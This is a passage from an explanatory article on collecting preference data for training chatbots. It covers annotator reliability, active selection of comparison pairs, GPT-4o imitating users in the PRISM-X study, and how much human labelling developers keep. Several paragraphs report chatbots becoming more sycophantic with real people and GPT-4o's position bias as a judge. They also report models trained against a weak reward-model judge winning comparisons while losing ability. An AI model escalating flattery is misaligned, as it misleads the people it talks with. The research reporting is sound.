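With a gap of 1, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The information in a verdict also grows with β², so one verdict from the first annotator is as informative as about seven from the second. On an obvious pair, with a gap of 4, the less reliable annotator's verdict is more informative, because their occasional mistakes help to show how large the gap is, while the reliable annotator's choice is almost certain in advance. Under this model, a developer should save experts for close calls.

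The proof that choosing both together works better than choosing one alone assumes that the developer knows each annotator's reliability. In practice the developer has to estimate it from past choices, as was done with PRISM. But the model has only one true set of scores, so an annotator with unusual values can only appear unreliable. Selecting annotators this way on questions of taste or politics would tend to leave out minorities.

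Actively selecting which pairs to label may not be worthwhile with current models. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four open models with up to seven billion parameters on either random or selected pairs, using labels from AI judges and reward models. Selection gave no consistent improvement in win rates and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which lost almost nothing on general ability tests with selected pairs but around 10 points in some settings with random ones, though that loss varied widely between runs.

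The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of pairs. When the judge was a small, older reward model, some trained models won over 90% of comparisons but lost more than 10 points on the ability tests.

The result counts against only one way of selecting pairs. Oh and colleagues' rule first picked prompts where the model was most uncertain, then pairs whose implied scores were furthest apart. By the formula above, a large gap in scores is often a reason to skip a pair. The extra computing time would also matter less if each label came from a person and cost several dollars. Oh and colleagues used selection to choose which pairs to label, so their result doesn't contradict that of Xu and colleagues, who used it to find mistakes in existing labels.

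### Simulated users

An AI judge normally applies one standard for everyone. If it could imitate particular people instead, a developer could collect varied preferences without recruiting a varied panel. *PRISM-X* tested this alongside its experiment with returning participants. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and wishes for AI behaviour, then had it rank the same four chatbots. Before ranking, GPT-4o either read the participant's real conversations or held its own, depending on the version of the test. The comparison covered 1,855 rankings by 497 people.

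| | GPT-4o reading real conversations | GPT-4o holding its own | The person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the chatbots | 0.99 | 0.98 | Not applicable |
| Named the person's favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Put a pair of chatbots in the person's order | 61% | 56% | 79% |

Random guessing would identify the favourite 25% of the time and order a pair correctly 50% of the time. The share of pairs in the last row is calculated from Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The last column compares each person's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same session, which sets a realistic upper limit for a simulator.

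The high correlations are based on only four chatbots, two of which people clearly preferred to the other two. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it reversed the order of the top two, although people also showed little preference between them.

Judging by the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, the most popular chatbot came first in about a third of people's rankings. A program that ignored the profiles and always named that chatbot would therefore have matched the 32.3%.

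A simulator can get the population right and individuals wrong because its mistakes cancel out in the total. If it assigned favourites at random but matched the share of people who favoured each chatbot, it would reproduce the overall ranking yet name the right favourite for only about 27% of people. Position bias can also cancel out. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, but Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so no chatbot gained overall. In a fixed order, the bias would have favoured whichever came first.

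A developer could use simulated users for a first ranking of a few finished chatbots. They are a poor substitute for people when the aim is to adapt a chatbot to each user. A simulator with accurate overall results may also still be wrong about a minority, because errors about a small group hardly affect the total.

Simulated users are also unsuitable for collecting new conversations. GPT-4o's conversations tended towards general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration. GPT-4o's conversations were also much more alike than people's, especially about emotional wellbeing. An AI grader scored its messages 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy and 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 1.2 and 7.3 for people's messages.

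Flattery escalated when the chatbots talked with people, with a more sycophantic message from either side predicting a more sycophantic reply. But when they talked with simulated users, the chatbots became less sycophantic after a sycophantic message. A developer who tested only on simulated users could miss the escalation.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues call their prompting of it relatively naive. They mention but did not test newer simulators such as HumanLM, which was trained to match real users' behaviour. A stronger model would probably have less position bias, judging by the pattern in PaLM 2. It would still have only the profile to work from, and a few sentences about someone's values may not be enough to predict which of two pleasant conversations they would prefer.

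### What developers still ask people to do

Liu and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that many systems keep some human supervision, because a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort training, but they don't say how much supervision is kept. There is little evidence about particular models, and most of it concerns older ones. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mentions human comparisons, whereas Tülu 3 took its new comparisons from GPT-4o.

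These documents don't give the proportion of human to AI comparisons or explain whether annotators or written principles prevail when they conflict. It is also unclear how often companies train on human comparisons and how often they only use them to check an AI judge. This affects cost because a few thousand labels may be enough to check a judge, while Meta used more than a million to train Llama 2's reward models. Annotators also have less influence if their labels are only used for checking, since the labels can reveal that the judge is wrong but the developer decides what to do about it.
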